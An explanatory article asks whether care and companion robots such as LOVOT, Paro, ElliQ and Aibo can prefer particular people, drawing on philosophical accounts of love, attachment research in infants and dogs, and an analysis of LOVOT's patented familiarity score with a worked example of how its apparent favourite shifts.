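# Can care robots form emotional bonds and prefer particular people, and why does it matter in care?

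## What are care robots, and what is said to be missing from them?

A care robot helps to look after older, ill or disabled people (care recipients) through physical tasks, company or both. One common objection to care robots is that they can look after a person but cannot care about that person in particular, or prefer them to someone else. A robot can bring the right tablets at eight o'clock and greet the care recipient by name, but it would do the same for whoever moved into the room next week.

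The objection applies most strongly to companion robots, which are care robots meant mainly for company and emotional comfort, because makers design many of them to seem fond of people.

### The machines and how common they are

Engineers usually separate robots that help physically from robots that help socially, though some do both. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) defines socially assistive robots as machines that help people through social rather than physical interaction, for instance by coaching them through exercises, prompting them to take medicine or keeping them company.

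Lifting and fetching robots do heavy care work, such as helping to move a person from bed to wheelchair or carrying linen and meals. Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, and offers up to 1 million yen for a machine that helps with transfers or bathing, compared with 300,000 yen for other devices. But only 9.1% of Japanese residential homes used a robotic transfer aid every day in October 2025, while 66.7% used a bed sensor, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026), a French report on a national survey of 8,955 care establishments. The figure was higher in a local survey that counted every type of care robot. In Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, a questionnaire on robots and digital tools from late 2025, 18.6% of 1,386 care providers had introduced care robots and another 8.9% had partly introduced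 them. Only about one in six providers replied, and those with robots may have been more likely to reply.

Care robots in private homes are still mostly experiments. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a New Hampshire couple who took in a robot after their second service dog died. The robot is a Stretch 4, a wheeled model that people have compared to a coat rack. A university laboratory runs the trial. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room and prompts the husband, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water.

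Other care robots resemble animals or pets. Paro is a robotic baby seal with white fur that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. LOVOT, from the Japanese company Groove X, is a warm, wheeled, pet-like robot that raises its arms for a hug and, over time, approaches some members of a household more than others. The largest published figure is for a simpler line of robot pets called Joy for All. Their American maker, Ageless Innovation (2026), reported that cumulative "adoptions" had passed 750,000 in 2025, a total that includes pets no longer in use.

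ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking table-top device with a swivelling head that starts conversations without being prompted. New York State had given out roughly 900 of them by mid-2024, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). By July 2026, thousands of American homes had an ElliQ, according to Intuition Robotics (2026). Washington State had by then begun offering the device through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, as the company announced in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026).

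The newest kind is the humanoid that speaks using a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT. Most are trials or showpieces. In August 2026 Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* described a nursing home in Shenzhen where one humanoid leads tai chi and another robot, Wukong, listens to a resident's story, then summarises her feelings and offers words of comfort. A Japanese care home operator has been testing a humanoid called cinnamon since July, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a press release from the robot's maker. CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients* shows Mirokai, a talking robot about four feet tall, running trivia games at a Californian day centre where most clients have dementia. Routine use is rare. In the Japanese national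 survey, only 1.0% of establishments, across all types of service, used a conversational robot every day. ABC News adds that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and that one that trips could injure a person who cannot easily get out of its way.

In 2026, a companion robot used in care is more likely to be a furry robotic pet or, in parts of the United States, a tabletop device than a robot with arms and legs.

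### Caring for, caring about and the one-way bond

The objection distinguishes two meanings of "care". Caring for someone means meeting their needs, while caring about someone means being concerned for them for their own sake. People can do either without the other. A son who lives abroad may care about his mother a great deal but leave her washing and feeding to others. An agency nurse on a single night shift may wash and feed her well and never think of her again.

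The New Hampshire robot does a little of the work of caring for someone, and its makers are content with that. The head of the company behind it told ABC News that its plain looks suit a practical machine, whereas a humanoid would set expectations very high. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose laboratory runs the trial, wants to ease the burden on the wife who looks after her husband, and notes that a caregiver does far more than provide company. Nobody in that home has to wonder whether the robot is fond of them, but the question arises immediately with Paro, LOVOT or ElliQ because their designers deliberately gave them signs of affection.

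Attachment is different from caring about someone. It is a lasting tie to a particular individual, marked by seeking closeness, distress at separation and comfort in that individual's presence. Psychologists developed the idea by studying infants and their parents. A one-year-old clings to her mother long before she can be concerned for her mother's good. Caring about someone is also possible without attachment, as when a doctor wants a patient to recover for the patient's own sake but doesn't miss him when he goes home.

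A bond is one-way when a person is attached to a robot that is not attached to them. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, are an example in AP's November 2026 report *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship*. Sony runs a programme that lets owners who have to part with an Aibo donate it to a hospital or other facility. Yoshiyuki Katsuno, who oversees the programme, says these owners feel as though they were sending off their own child. He speaks for the manufacturer, but an owner who wants a new home for a machine, and not just a buyer, is plainly attached to it. The Aibo, by contrast, is a device programmed to store its owner's face, to bark, and to act happy when someone pets it.

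People also grow attached to houses and wedding rings, and hardly anyone objects. But an Aibo, unlike a ring, behaves as if it returned the feeling. Companion robots can therefore be accused of deceiving their users, a charge the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made in 2006.

### Four claims in one

People who say that a robot cannot really care usually have several things in mind at once. Spelled out, the objection contains four claims:

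1. Robots have no feelings.
2. Robots have no attachment to individuals.
3. Robots therefore cannot take part in a mutual relationship.
4. This makes their use in care worse, or wrong.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, even though each seems to imply the next.

If robots feel nothing, whether they can still be attached to someone depends on what attachment requires. A machine could stay near one person for years, search for her when she left and settle when she came back. It would show all the outward signs psychologists use to recognise attachment in a child. Anyone who thinks those signs are sufficient has to accept that an unfeeling robot can be attached. People who think distress has to hurt to count as distress will disagree, even if both sides agree completely about how the robot works.

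Even if robots have no attachments, a mutual relationship with one may still be possible, because many human relationships do without attachment. A patient and a physiotherapist who meet every week for a year depend on each other's effort and adjust to each other's habits, but neither need miss the other when treatment ends. A robot may be unable to do its part even in a relationship like this, perhaps because a machine cannot owe anybody anything, but that would be a separate argument from its lack of attachment. The Star quotes a critic of ElliQ who fears that users may stop wanting to see their friends and so lose the "beautiful reciprocity" of social life. Her worry is about ordinary give and take, much of which happens between people who are not especially attached to one another.

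Finally, even if no robot can take part in a mutual relationship, using one in care may do no harm, and sometimes people want a robot because it lacks that emotional tie. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz review a study of spouses and other relatives who looked after people with dementia. These carers were so attached to the person that they found it hard to restrict what the person did. They wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party that would get the person to take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. A robot with the same attachment would presumably have had the same difficulty. The people with dementia, however, might see the robot's role differently.

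Some concerns about care robots hardly depend on the robots' inner states. In *Expert Comment*, a piece for the University of Oxford, the ethicist Emmer De Albuquerque Green argues that people in care need access to compassionate human support, and that they may lose it if policy makers treat technology as the answer to a shortage of carers without also investing in people. That loss would result from decisions about budgets and staffing. A robot's inability to form a bond makes the loss serious if the robot replaces a person, but matters much less if the robot adds to human care. Cost is an even clearer example, because a day centre could spend the money on staff whether or not the robot had feelings. A Mirokai can cost as much as $80,000, according to CBS News.

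### What the ethical literature contains

The worry about bonds is one of many in a large literature on the ethics of care robots. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) aims to map all of it for people who must decide whether to use such robots. In February and March 2023, the researchers searched four databases with terms for ethics, social robots and old age. They screened 1,518 publications by title and abstract, obtained the full text of 295 and kept 248. They included only robots with a physical body, not virtual avatars, and only those whose main purpose is social.

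They then sorted their findings using five principles: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it). They recorded an opportunity where using a robot would promote one of these principles and a hazard where it would violate one. They listed a point as an unsettled question if principles conflicted on it or if the facts or concepts were too unclear. This produced 60 categories at the broadest level. The team did not grade the quality of the arguments, and after the first 100 publications they coded a passage only if it raised something new or illustrated a point especially well. The review therefore shows which arguments exist, but it is a poor guide to how common or how good they are.

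Leineweber and colleagues list deception about personal bonds that do not exist among the hazards for care recipients. The standard case is Paro, a robotic seal. Some authors suggest that a person with dementia may get the full benefit, such as less stress, only if he or she to some degree takes Paro for a living animal. Leineweber and colleagues report that the literature has not resolved whether the benefit justifies the deception, and they do not try to resolve it because they meant to describe the debate, not judge it. But by describing the bonds as nonexistent, they already accept that the robot has no attachment and that the relationship is not mutual.

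The same review lists advantages of a robot's lack of personal involvement. Some authors argue that a machine with no interests of its own intrudes less on privacy than a human carer. Others point out that a robot that treats everyone the same, whatever their age, race or gender, may avoid the biases of human staff. So authors can see a robot's lack of favourites as a loss or a gain, depending on which value they are considering.

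Part of the disagreement is over what "care" means. In their review, Leineweber and colleagues use the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's distinction between goal-oriented care, which aims at an outcome such as getting a needed object to someone, and practice-oriented care, which includes the social and empathic exchange while someone brings it. Most authors in the review hold that robots cannot at present give practice-oriented care; one formulation is that they "take care, but do not care". Writers who think good care must be practice-oriented will quickly conclude from the one-way bond that robots do not belong in care, while those who look at outcomes will first ask whether the person is worse off. Leineweber and colleagues complain that much of the literature uses the concept of care without saying which meaning is intended.

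They write that much of the debate consists of speculative hope and fear, and that many claims about effects on quality of life lack sufficient empirical support. Their search ended only months after the release of ChatGPT, too early to capture much writing about companion robots that use language models to converse.

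## What does it take to prefer one person to another?

In one sense, preferring a person means having a stable tendency to choose or favour them. A cat that always settles on the same person's lap has this kind of preference, called a functional preference, and anyone can establish this by watching. The term describes behaviour and the mechanism behind it, and does not imply any feeling.

People who deny that a robot could prefer anyone usually have a stronger sense of "prefer" in mind. A daughter visiting a care home wants to see her own mother. She would be upset if her mother came to harm, and an hour with a more cheerful resident would not make up for missing a visit with her mother. Philosophers have studied this kind of preference mainly as love and friendship, and they mostly ask what the lover values and why. Psychologists have studied it mainly as attachment, and they look for behaviour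 that an observer can record.

### Four accounts of love

In this literature, "love" includes the love of parents, children and friends as well as romantic love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) describes it roughly as caring about another person as the person she is, for her own sake.

Much of the debate goes back to an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man sees two people drowning, one of them his wife, and can save only one. If he reasons that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, goes further and says the correct number of thoughts is zero. He adds that the man's love matters rather than the marriage, since the couple might detest each other. If the man loves her, her being in trouble is all the reason he needs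 to save her. Favouring someone because of who they are to you is called partiality, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from.

Frankfurt thinks love comes from the lover's will. The lover wants the beloved to do well for its own sake, not as a means to something else. This concern shapes what the lover does and how he orders his priorities, and he cannot start or stop it by choice. Strong feelings often accompany love, but Frankfurt does not think they are essential. He also does not think love is a response to the beloved's merits. He loved his own children before he knew much about them, and they became precious to him because he loved them.

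Frankfurt contrasts the lover with someone devoted to helping the sick. Her concern may be just as unselfish as the lover's, but she could pick her patients at random from those who are ill enough, because each is an acceptable substitute for the others. A lover cannot be indifferent to whom he is helping.

One objection to Frankfurt's account is that it makes love too arbitrary. In *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, Bagley discusses Troy Jollimore's example of a man who has exactly the concern Frankfurt describes, but for a 1959 baseball card. Bagley thinks that if the man sees nothing about the card that gives him a reason to care about it, his attitude looks more like a compulsive tic than like love.

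In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, Velleman (1999) argues that the reason to love someone is their worth as a person. He starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that every person has a special value because people can act for reasons and care about things reflectively. Everyone owes everyone else respect for this value, and love is a further, optional response to it. The lover drops the emotional defences that people normally keep up, and so can be moved or hurt by this person. Sympathy and a wish to help often follow, but Velleman denies that they are part of love itself, because he thinks people can love a relative whom they cannot stand to be near and have no wish to look after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the wish to help may still be there in such cases, but weaker than the wish to keep away.

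Even if everyone has this worth, each person loves only a few others. Velleman thinks this is because only some people show their worth in a way that happens to move that particular person. This explains the lover's choice but doesn't justify it.

Niko Kolodny (2003) thinks that the relationship justifies love. As Bagley explains the view, to love someone is to treat your relationship with them as a reason for partiality and for being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to them. Kolodny asks you to imagine waking up one day to find that your child or closest friend meant nothing to you, though neither of you had changed and you remembered everything. He expects that you would be alarmed and think something had gone wrong with you, much as if you had stopped fearing what is plainly dangerous. That thought would be mistaken if love needed no reasons.

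Bagley accepts this for many attachments, including those to animals and even to things, but doubts that it fully covers friendship and romance. Parents at a school recital rightly enjoy the playing because the player is their child, but a friend would feel patronised if we enjoyed his jokes only because he was our friend. Unrequited love is also awkward for Kolodny, because there may be no relationship to value. Kolodny treats such cases as attraction, not love.

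Robert Nozick's 1989 account involves both parties most deeply. On his view, lovers want to form a "we" with a particular person and want that person to want it too. Once they succeed, they pool their well-being, so that what is bad for one is bad for the other, and they give up deciding certain things alone. For example, someone who finds an interesting article may leave it for his partner because she would enjoy it more and only one of them needs to read it. Critics object that such a union leaves both partners too little independence and turns concern for the other into a kind of self-interest, since each partner's good has become part of the other's.

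Even Nozick requires only that the lover wants the love returned. A parent can love a newborn who cannot yet love anyone back. Love can therefore be real when only one side feels it, so what a person can feel for a robot is a separate question from what the robot can give.

### Why would someone just as good not do?

McKeever, discussing Frankfurt, gives the example of Josie, who is in love with Jason, a political activist with a good sense of humour. If she really loves him, a funnier activist would not do instead. Yet if she loves him because of these qualities, it seems that she has equal reason to love another activist who is just as funny, and even a reason to "trade up" to a funnier one.

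Friends and loved ones are irreplaceable, meaning that an equally pleasant or useful substitute would not do. By contrast, someone who swaps a ten-dollar note for two fives loses nothing. Irreplaceability is hard to reconcile with the fact that people love each other for their qualities.

The puzzle is especially clear for qualities that make someone good at looking after us. Bagley remarks that knowing exactly how to treat a person who is in a bad mood is as valuable in a valet as in a partner. A person who wanted only that skill would have no reason to mind if an equally skilled valet took over.

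A unique combination of qualities would make a loved person irreplaceable in practice, but not in principle. Velleman compares this to a job description so narrow that only one applicant fits it. Anyone else who turned up with the same qualities would do. People also go on loving a parent whose wit and memory have faded, which they could hardly do if love depended on an exact list of traits.

Frankfurt avoids the difficulty because he doesn't think love is based on qualities. Velleman solves it with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value. A person has dignity, and the proper response to dignity is to appreciate her without comparing her with anyone. All people have this value equally, but that gives nobody a reason to exchange one person for another. Velleman thinks this also explains how adults can tell a child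 both that she is special and that everyone is. Bagley grants that this is a profound truth but calls it cold comfort to somebody who wants to be special to certain people. A resident who wonders whether her carer is fond of her would probably find little comfort in it.

Nozick argues that a lover who left his partner for someone better would destroy the "we" he identifies with, and so destroy part of himself. Neera Badhwar objects that on this view the lover could never stop loving his partner, whatever she turned into, which would be addiction rather than love.

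Kolodny and Neil Delaney explain the preference by the couple's shared history. The man may meet another kind and funny woman, but he has not brought up children with her or nursed her through an illness. This explanation fits ordinary experience best, and it shows why someone who might have loved any of several people will not later swap the one he chose. But it is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that having loved someone in the past does not obviously justify loving them now, and that it remains unclear which facts about a shared past would.

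History also suggests a way to test whom or what someone loves. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, defends the philosopher Robert Kraut's comparison between love and proper names. The word "stapler" applies to anything that fits the description of a stapler, but a name belongs to one person because a chain of past uses leads back to that person. It continues to refer to him even if most of what we believe about him is false. Similarly, love for a particular person does not transfer to someone else who fits the same description. We can test whether a man loves his wife or only a type of woman by asking whether he would have the same attitude toward a different woman of that type.

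Derek Parfit disagreed about the extreme version of this test. He imagined falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses a machine that makes an exact replica of her, including her memories. Parfit held that he ought to love the replica and that any reason for refusing would be a bad one. Grau thinks a lover can reasonably resist the swap. Their dispute matters less for everyday relationships, because Parfit's argument depends on the replica having Mary's memories and character. It gives nobody a reason to exchange an old friend for an equally amusing stranger.

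### Attachment in infants and dogs

Attachment research offers a way to tell from the outside whether one creature is tied to another, which none of these accounts does. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded it, thought that infants evolved a tendency to stay close to a caregiver because it kept them safe. An attached child seeks comfort from the caregiver, protests at separation, and uses the caregiver as a secure base from which to explore. Mary Ainsworth, the psychologist who worked with him, later described bonds of this kind as ones in which the partner is a unique individual whom nobody else can replace. Her idea is very like the philosophers' irreplaceability, but it came from watching children.

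Ainsworth's strange situation test, developed in the 1960s, puts a child of about one year in an unfamiliar room with toys. In a series of episodes lasting about three minutes each, a stranger comes in and the mother twice leaves and returns, leaving the child sometimes with the stranger and sometimes alone. Observers record whether the child explores, how it reacts to being left and, above all, what it does when the mother comes back. Many children go to her, calm down and return to the toys, which psychologists call secure attachment. Some turn away from her, and others cling to her but stay angry. Psychologists consider these children attached too, though insecurely, so a lack of tears doesn't mean there is no bond.

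The stranger makes this a test of preference, because if any friendly adult could calm the child, the test would show only that the child wanted company.

In 1998 József Topál and colleagues in Budapest adapted the same test for dogs and observed 51 of them with their owners and a stranger. The dogs played and explored more when the owner was there, greeted the owner more eagerly than the stranger and tended to wait at the door when the owner had gone. Krueger, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) review this and later work in *Human–dog relationships as a working framework for exploring human–robot attachment* and conclude that dogs may form a bond with their owners that resembles a child's in behaviour: the dogs seek protection in danger, want more contact and protest at separation.

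In the early dog studies, the episodes always came in the same order, so a dog that played less towards the end might have been bored or tired. But when two British researchers varied the order in 2008, dogs still explored and played more in their owner's presence. The evidence for attachment in dogs is therefore fairly good, and much better than owners' own reports. In an online study by Riddoch (2021), in *Human—Robot Companionship*, owners said that physical affection, enthusiasm and staying close were important to the bond with their dog. These behaviours help explain why people feel attached to a dog, but they don't show that the dog prefers its owner, because it could behave the same way towards anyone who fed it.

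Dogs become attached to particular people, although they have no language and presumably never consider whether a relationship gives them reasons to act. Attachment to one person therefore requires neither speech nor moral reasoning. It may not require a long shared history either. Márta Gácsi and colleagues reported in 2001 that adult dogs in rescue centres began to show signs of attachment to a new handler after only three short sessions together.

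Attachment still falls short of love in Frankfurt's sense, because nothing in the strange situation shows that the infant cares about its mother's good. The philosopher Monique Wonderly, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines the two ideas. She argues that, at least in romantic love, the beloved must matter both for her own sake and to the lover, and she uses attachment to explain the second requirement.

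### Six conditions

These accounts and attachment research together provide a working list of what preferring and caring about one person involves. Each item comes from at least one of the philosophers or psychologists, though none of them proposes exactly this list.

1. **Recognition.** The one who cares can tell this person from others.
2. **Different treatment.** They behave differently towards this person.
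3. **Shared history.** They do so because of what has passed between the two of them.
4. **No substitute.** They would not accept someone else who was equally rewarding.
5. **Concern.** They want this person to do well for the person's own sake.
6. **Something felt or at stake.** It matters to the one who cares how things go for this person.

The list leaves out returned affection, because a parent can love a newborn who can't yet love them back. The list is also not a definition of love. Bagley argues that there are several kinds of love, each with its own reasons, and someone who lacks one of the six items may still love in one of these ways.

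Several philosophers would remove or change a condition. Frankfurt loved his children before he had any history with them, so "history" must include kinship if parents are to meet that condition. Even then, it excludes a man who has loved a woman from a distance for years. Parfit would accept an exact replica as a substitute, and Badhwar concludes that even a beloved person is replaceable in principle, although lovers do not experience it that way. Velleman would remove the condition of concern, since he thinks people can love someone without wanting to benefit them.

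The last condition is the most contested. Frankfurt says that love is not essentially a matter of feeling or belief, and that it may be cool, so he would reject a condition based on feeling alone. But he also holds that a lover is invested in the beloved, gaining when the beloved does well and suffering when she does not, which is why the condition reads "felt or at stake". He thinks this is because lovers identify with those they love and so share their interests. Whiting (2025) questions this reasoning, contrasting it with the view of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who saw love as detached attention to someone quite separate from oneself. On Murdoch's view, a lover might have less at stake personally than Frankfurt supposes, though she would still have to care what happened to the other person.

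Four cases show how the conditions come apart.

| | Devoted daughter | Conscientious nurse | Dog | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different treatment | Yes | Only as needs differ | Yes | No |
| Shared history | Yes | No | Yes, sometimes brief | No |
| No substitute | Yes | No | Largely | No |
| Concern | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Something felt or at stake | Yes | Yes | Very probably | No |

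The daughter meets all six conditions, and all four philosophers could call her attitude love, though they would explain it differently. The nurse resembles Frankfurt's helper of the sick. She can tell her patients apart and adjusts her care to each. She wants them to recover for their own sakes, and a bad night on the ward troubles her. But if Mrs Jones moves to another ward and Mrs Smith takes her bed, Mrs Smith gets the same attention. The nurse cares about her patients without preferring any of them. Whether people in care need more than this is a separate question.

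The dog is nearly the opposite case. It usually has a clear favourite, and the tests suggest that a friendly stranger does not fully make up for the owner's absence. It is much harder to say whether a dog wants its owner to do well for the owner's own sake. A dog that whines beside an injured owner may be concerned for him, or it may be frightened for itself. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* argues that dogs and cats do at least care about things. On this view, to care about something is to be afraid when it is threatened, relieved when the danger passes, and angry or disappointed when it is harmed. The article holds that dogs and cats have these emotions, unlike missiles and computers. That is plausible for a missile, but the claim that it must be true of every computer needs a separate argument.

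The thermostat has a goal in the sense that it turns on the heating when the room gets cold, but it does not respond to particular people. An engineer could easily change that by adding a camera and software that recognise one resident's face and warm the lounge to 23 degrees whenever she comes in, instead of the 20 degrees everybody else gets. The thermostat would then have a functional preference for her, because it would distinguish her from other people and treat her differently. If it had arrived at 23 degrees by recording how she turned the dial over the winter, it would also, in a thin sense, be treating her differently because of their past. Yet it would do the same for any resident who had turned the dial as she did, and it would be no worse off if she never came back.

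## How does a robot come to act as if it had a favourite person?

A companion robot acts as if it had a favourite person by identifying people, recording how each of them treats it, turning that record into a score and using the score to guide its movements. LOVOT is the best example to study because its maker, GROOVE X, has described the design in a series of patents.

GROOVE X's patents are a reasonable guide to how LOVOT works, though the numbers in them are only examples. Companies can patent things they never build, but GROOVE X asks before applying for a patent whether the product contains the invention or will, according to *LOVOT*, a profile by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

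### From a face to a hug

The robot first has to tell people apart. The horn on LOVOT's head holds a camera that sees in all directions, microphones that detect where a voice is coming from, and a thermal camera that distinguishes people from objects, according to GROOVE X's *Emotional Robotics*. CyberLink, which supplies the face-recognition software, notes that faces are hard to recognise from such a low, wide-angle camera. *Autonomously acting robot* (Hayashi, 2022), the most detailed of the patents and the work of GROOVE X's founder, adds height, hair colour, glasses, voice, smell and habits as clues. The robot might identify the father of a family, for example, as the person who is often out and hardly moves from the sofa when he is at home. The software groups similar sightings and uses a neural network to match each new sighting to a group. It treats the people it sees most often as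 the household, so nobody has to specify who lives there.

The software then classifies what each person does. Contact at about body temperature counts as a touch, and a touch followed by upward acceleration counts as a hug. A sudden strong force counts as violence. Another patent, GROOVE X's *Autonomously acting robot that understands physical contact* (2022), describes a robot that rates a touch as pleasant or unpleasant by its location and force. LOVOT also logs when someone holds it or changes its clothes, and relatives can read the log on a phone. Miki Ikegami, a spokesperson for GROOVE X, told BabyTech.jp that a day without a hug might prompt a family to ask whether Grandma is all right.

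These events change a score that Hayashi calls familiarity, which the robot keeps for each person. The score rises when the camera sees the person, when the person touches the robot or says its name, and when the robot hears phrases such as "you're cute". A hug can raise it considerably. The score falls when the person hits the robot, grabs it by the horn, shouts or calls it an idiot. It also falls over time. In Hayashi's example, everyone loses one point every ten minutes, or 144 points a day, so people keep a high score only if they continue to give the robot attention.

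Familiarity then steers the robot's behaviour in four bands:

- **Extremely high:** the robot approaches the person and makes an affectionate gesture.
- **Fairly high:** it approaches.
- **Fairly low:** it does nothing special.
- **Particularly low:** it moves away.

To ask for a hug, the robot sits down on the floor by pulling its wheels into its body, and raises its arms. If someone with a low score picks it up, it squirms by turning the hidden wheels in opposite directions, and its body swells and shrinks faster, as if it were breathing quickly. When someone with a high score holds it, it "breathes" slowly.

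The robot's behaviour depends on variables for curiosity, boredom and loneliness as well as familiarity. When curiosity is high, it may explore and ignore its favourite person. Familiarity can also affect a robot's appearance. *Autonomously acting robot that changes pupil* (Hayashi, 2019) describes a robot that copies features of a user's eyes, such as pupil size and eyelid shape, into the eyes on its own displays, and can use familiarity to decide whose eyes to copy.

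Hayashi describes a robot that shies away from a visitor and heads for a member of the family, who then feels "pleasure at being chosen and relied upon" and becomes fonder of the robot. In the abstract of *Autonomously acting robot exhibiting shyness* (2021), he states that the aim is to increase people's empathy toward the robot.

The owner's handbooks are consistent with this account. GROOVE X's *LOVOT LV101／LN101 くらしの手帳* (2022) tells owners that the robot will be quiet and nervous at first, but will gradually learn who the family are and begin to come to them for attention. GROOVE X's *LIFE with LOVOT* (2025) recommends at least 15 minutes of contact a day, and a hug almost every day for the first month. This advice makes sense if contact raises the score, but it also gets the owner into the habit of holding the robot. The 2022 handbook promises that after three months owners will notice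 a new tenderness in themselves.

### Kiwi and Mario

Lillian Hung, a nursing researcher at the University of British Columbia (UBC), studies how older people get on with two robots named Kiwi and Mango. UBC Magazine's *Can a robot be a friend?* reports that Kiwi has become "besties" with an elderly patient called Mario and stays close to him. It once followed him into the hallway and almost got into a lift. "Whoever interacts with it the most, that's who they become attached to," Hung says.

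The magazine doesn't name the model, but UBC IDEA Lab's *Lovot Robot*, a page from Hung's laboratory, confirms that Kiwi and Mango are LOVOTs. A familiarity score therefore probably explains Kiwi's behaviour, and Hung's remark is a fair summary of how such a score works. CTV News' *UBC researcher introduces AI powered 'social robots' to West Vancouver seniors facility* also describes the two robots as becoming more affectionate towards residents who interact with them more. Still, the story of Mario is an anecdote about one man, and it doesn't compare Kiwi's behaviour towards him with its behaviour towards other people, as Ainsworth's test of attachment does by including a stranger.

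People can feel that a robot has singled them out when it probably has not. In *It's always happy to see me*, Hung, Wong and colleagues (2025) took two LOVOT robots, Kiwi and Mango, to a Canadian care home for four weekly sessions with 36 residents. To protect the residents' privacy, they disabled the robots' cameras and kept them offline. Judy, a resident without cognitive impairment, still said, "It remembers me. It comes to me. It follows me." A LOVOT cannot recognise a face without its camera. It might have recognised her voice, but a robot that goes to anyone who calls it would have given her the same impression, so her account is poor evidence that it recognised her.

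A robot can seem attached to someone just by staying close to them. *Behavioral Design Focusing on Personal Distance to Elicit Attachment to Pet Robots* (Guard, Yamamoto and Shibuya, 2023) describes an experiment in Japan in which 16 people in their twenties watched a five-minute virtual-reality video every day for two weeks. The video showed four robots, one that stayed close to the viewer from the start and three that came closer at different rates. Each day the participants chose the robot that best fitted each of 30 statements about intimacy, passion and commitment. The robot that stayed close scored highest overall. At the end, seven people liked it best, and another seven preferred the robot that had done most of its approaching in the first week. One participant felt that the close robot was attached to them, although a robot in a video cannot tell one viewer from another. The sample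 was small and young, so the result may not apply in care homes, but it suggests why designers put so much effort into whom a robot approaches.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows what kind of preference a contact score produces. It is an illustration, not any maker's formula:

*today's score = 0.9 × yesterday's score + minutes of contact today*

Suppose Anna spends 30 minutes a day with the robot and Ben spends 10. Each score rises until it loses as much overnight as it gains during the day. Because the overnight loss is a tenth of the score, Anna's score levels off at 300 and Ben's at 100, ten times their daily minutes. If the robot approaches whoever has the higher score, it goes to Anna.

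Anna then goes into hospital. Her score shrinks by a tenth each day, while Ben's stays at 100. Her score falls below his on day 11 and is about 69 after 14 days. A new resident, Clara, moves in on the day Anna leaves and spends 30 minutes a day with the robot, as Anna did.

| Days since Anna left | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 197 | 100 | 103 |
| 7 | 143 | 100 | 157 |
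| 11 | 94 | 100 | 206 |
| 14 | 69 | 100 | 231 |

Clara's score passes Ben's on day 4 and Anna's on day 7, making Clara the robot's new favourite. This would take the same time whether Anna had lived with the robot for two months or ten years, because her score would have been about 300 either way. The robot's preference follows contact and involves no loyalty. An attached child or dog would protest when Anna left, but in the robot only her score falls.

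If Clara had never come, Anna could have become the robot's favourite again as easily as she lost that place. After two days at home, spending her usual 30 minutes with the robot, she would be ahead of Ben again. Her family might well think the robot was happy to have her back.

An engineer could make the robot seem more faithful by changing 0.9 to 0.99. Anna would then keep her lead over Ben for 109 days, longer than many hospital stays. But the rule would be the same, so an equally attentive newcomer would still replace her eventually. Hayashi's own example instead takes the same number of points from everyone. The gap between Anna and Ben would still close, but only as fast as Ben earned new points.

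### Other robots with favourites

Sony has tried two methods with its robot dog. In one, people became favourites by being registered, without first having to spend time with the robot. *Teaching the aibo*, part of Sony's manual for an older model, tells the owner to say "Owner registration", touch the sensor on the robot's head and follow its instructions. The robot could learn the names, voices and faces of up to three people this way and, according to the manual, would show them "special devotion".

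According to Sony's *Getting to know aibo*, the current Aibo learns faces without help and recognises people sooner the more often it sees them. It also develops likes and dislikes through experience. *Showing an object to aibo* says that it looks delighted when it sees someone it likes, and angry or uneasy when it sees someone it hates. *aibo's desires and emotions* attributes its friendliness to a "desire for your affection", which makes it come to people, try to play with them or whimper when they leave it alone. Sony's guides describe this behaviour in terms of feelings and give no formula, but it would need something like LOVOT's record for each person.

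Casio's Moflin is simpler. It is a ball of fur small enough to hold in two hands. Casio says it learns the voice and handling of the person who spends most time with it, and responds to that person with more affectionate sounds and wriggles. It has no wheels, so it cannot follow that person, who has to pick it up to notice the preference.

The Familiar, a furry four-legged prototype that the roboticist Colin Angle unveiled in May 2026, may go on sale in 2027. According to *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026), it learns the routines and moods of each person in the home and adjusts its response to each, for instance by nuzzling someone who seems stressed. A Familiar could treat each family member differently without favouring any of them, as a good nurse does with patients. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, says success would mean that people are more connected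 to their own lives, "not more attached to the machine". Nobody will know how well the robot does any of this until people have lived with one.

Some researchers have tried to build the workings of attachment into a robot. Lola Cañamero and her colleagues started from Bowlby's idea of the secure base. In their experiments, an Aibo robot dog explored unfamiliar objects, and novelty raised an internal variable called arousal. When arousal climbed too high, the robot stopped exploring and looked for a human. A touch or the sight of a face lowered arousal, and the robot went back to exploring.

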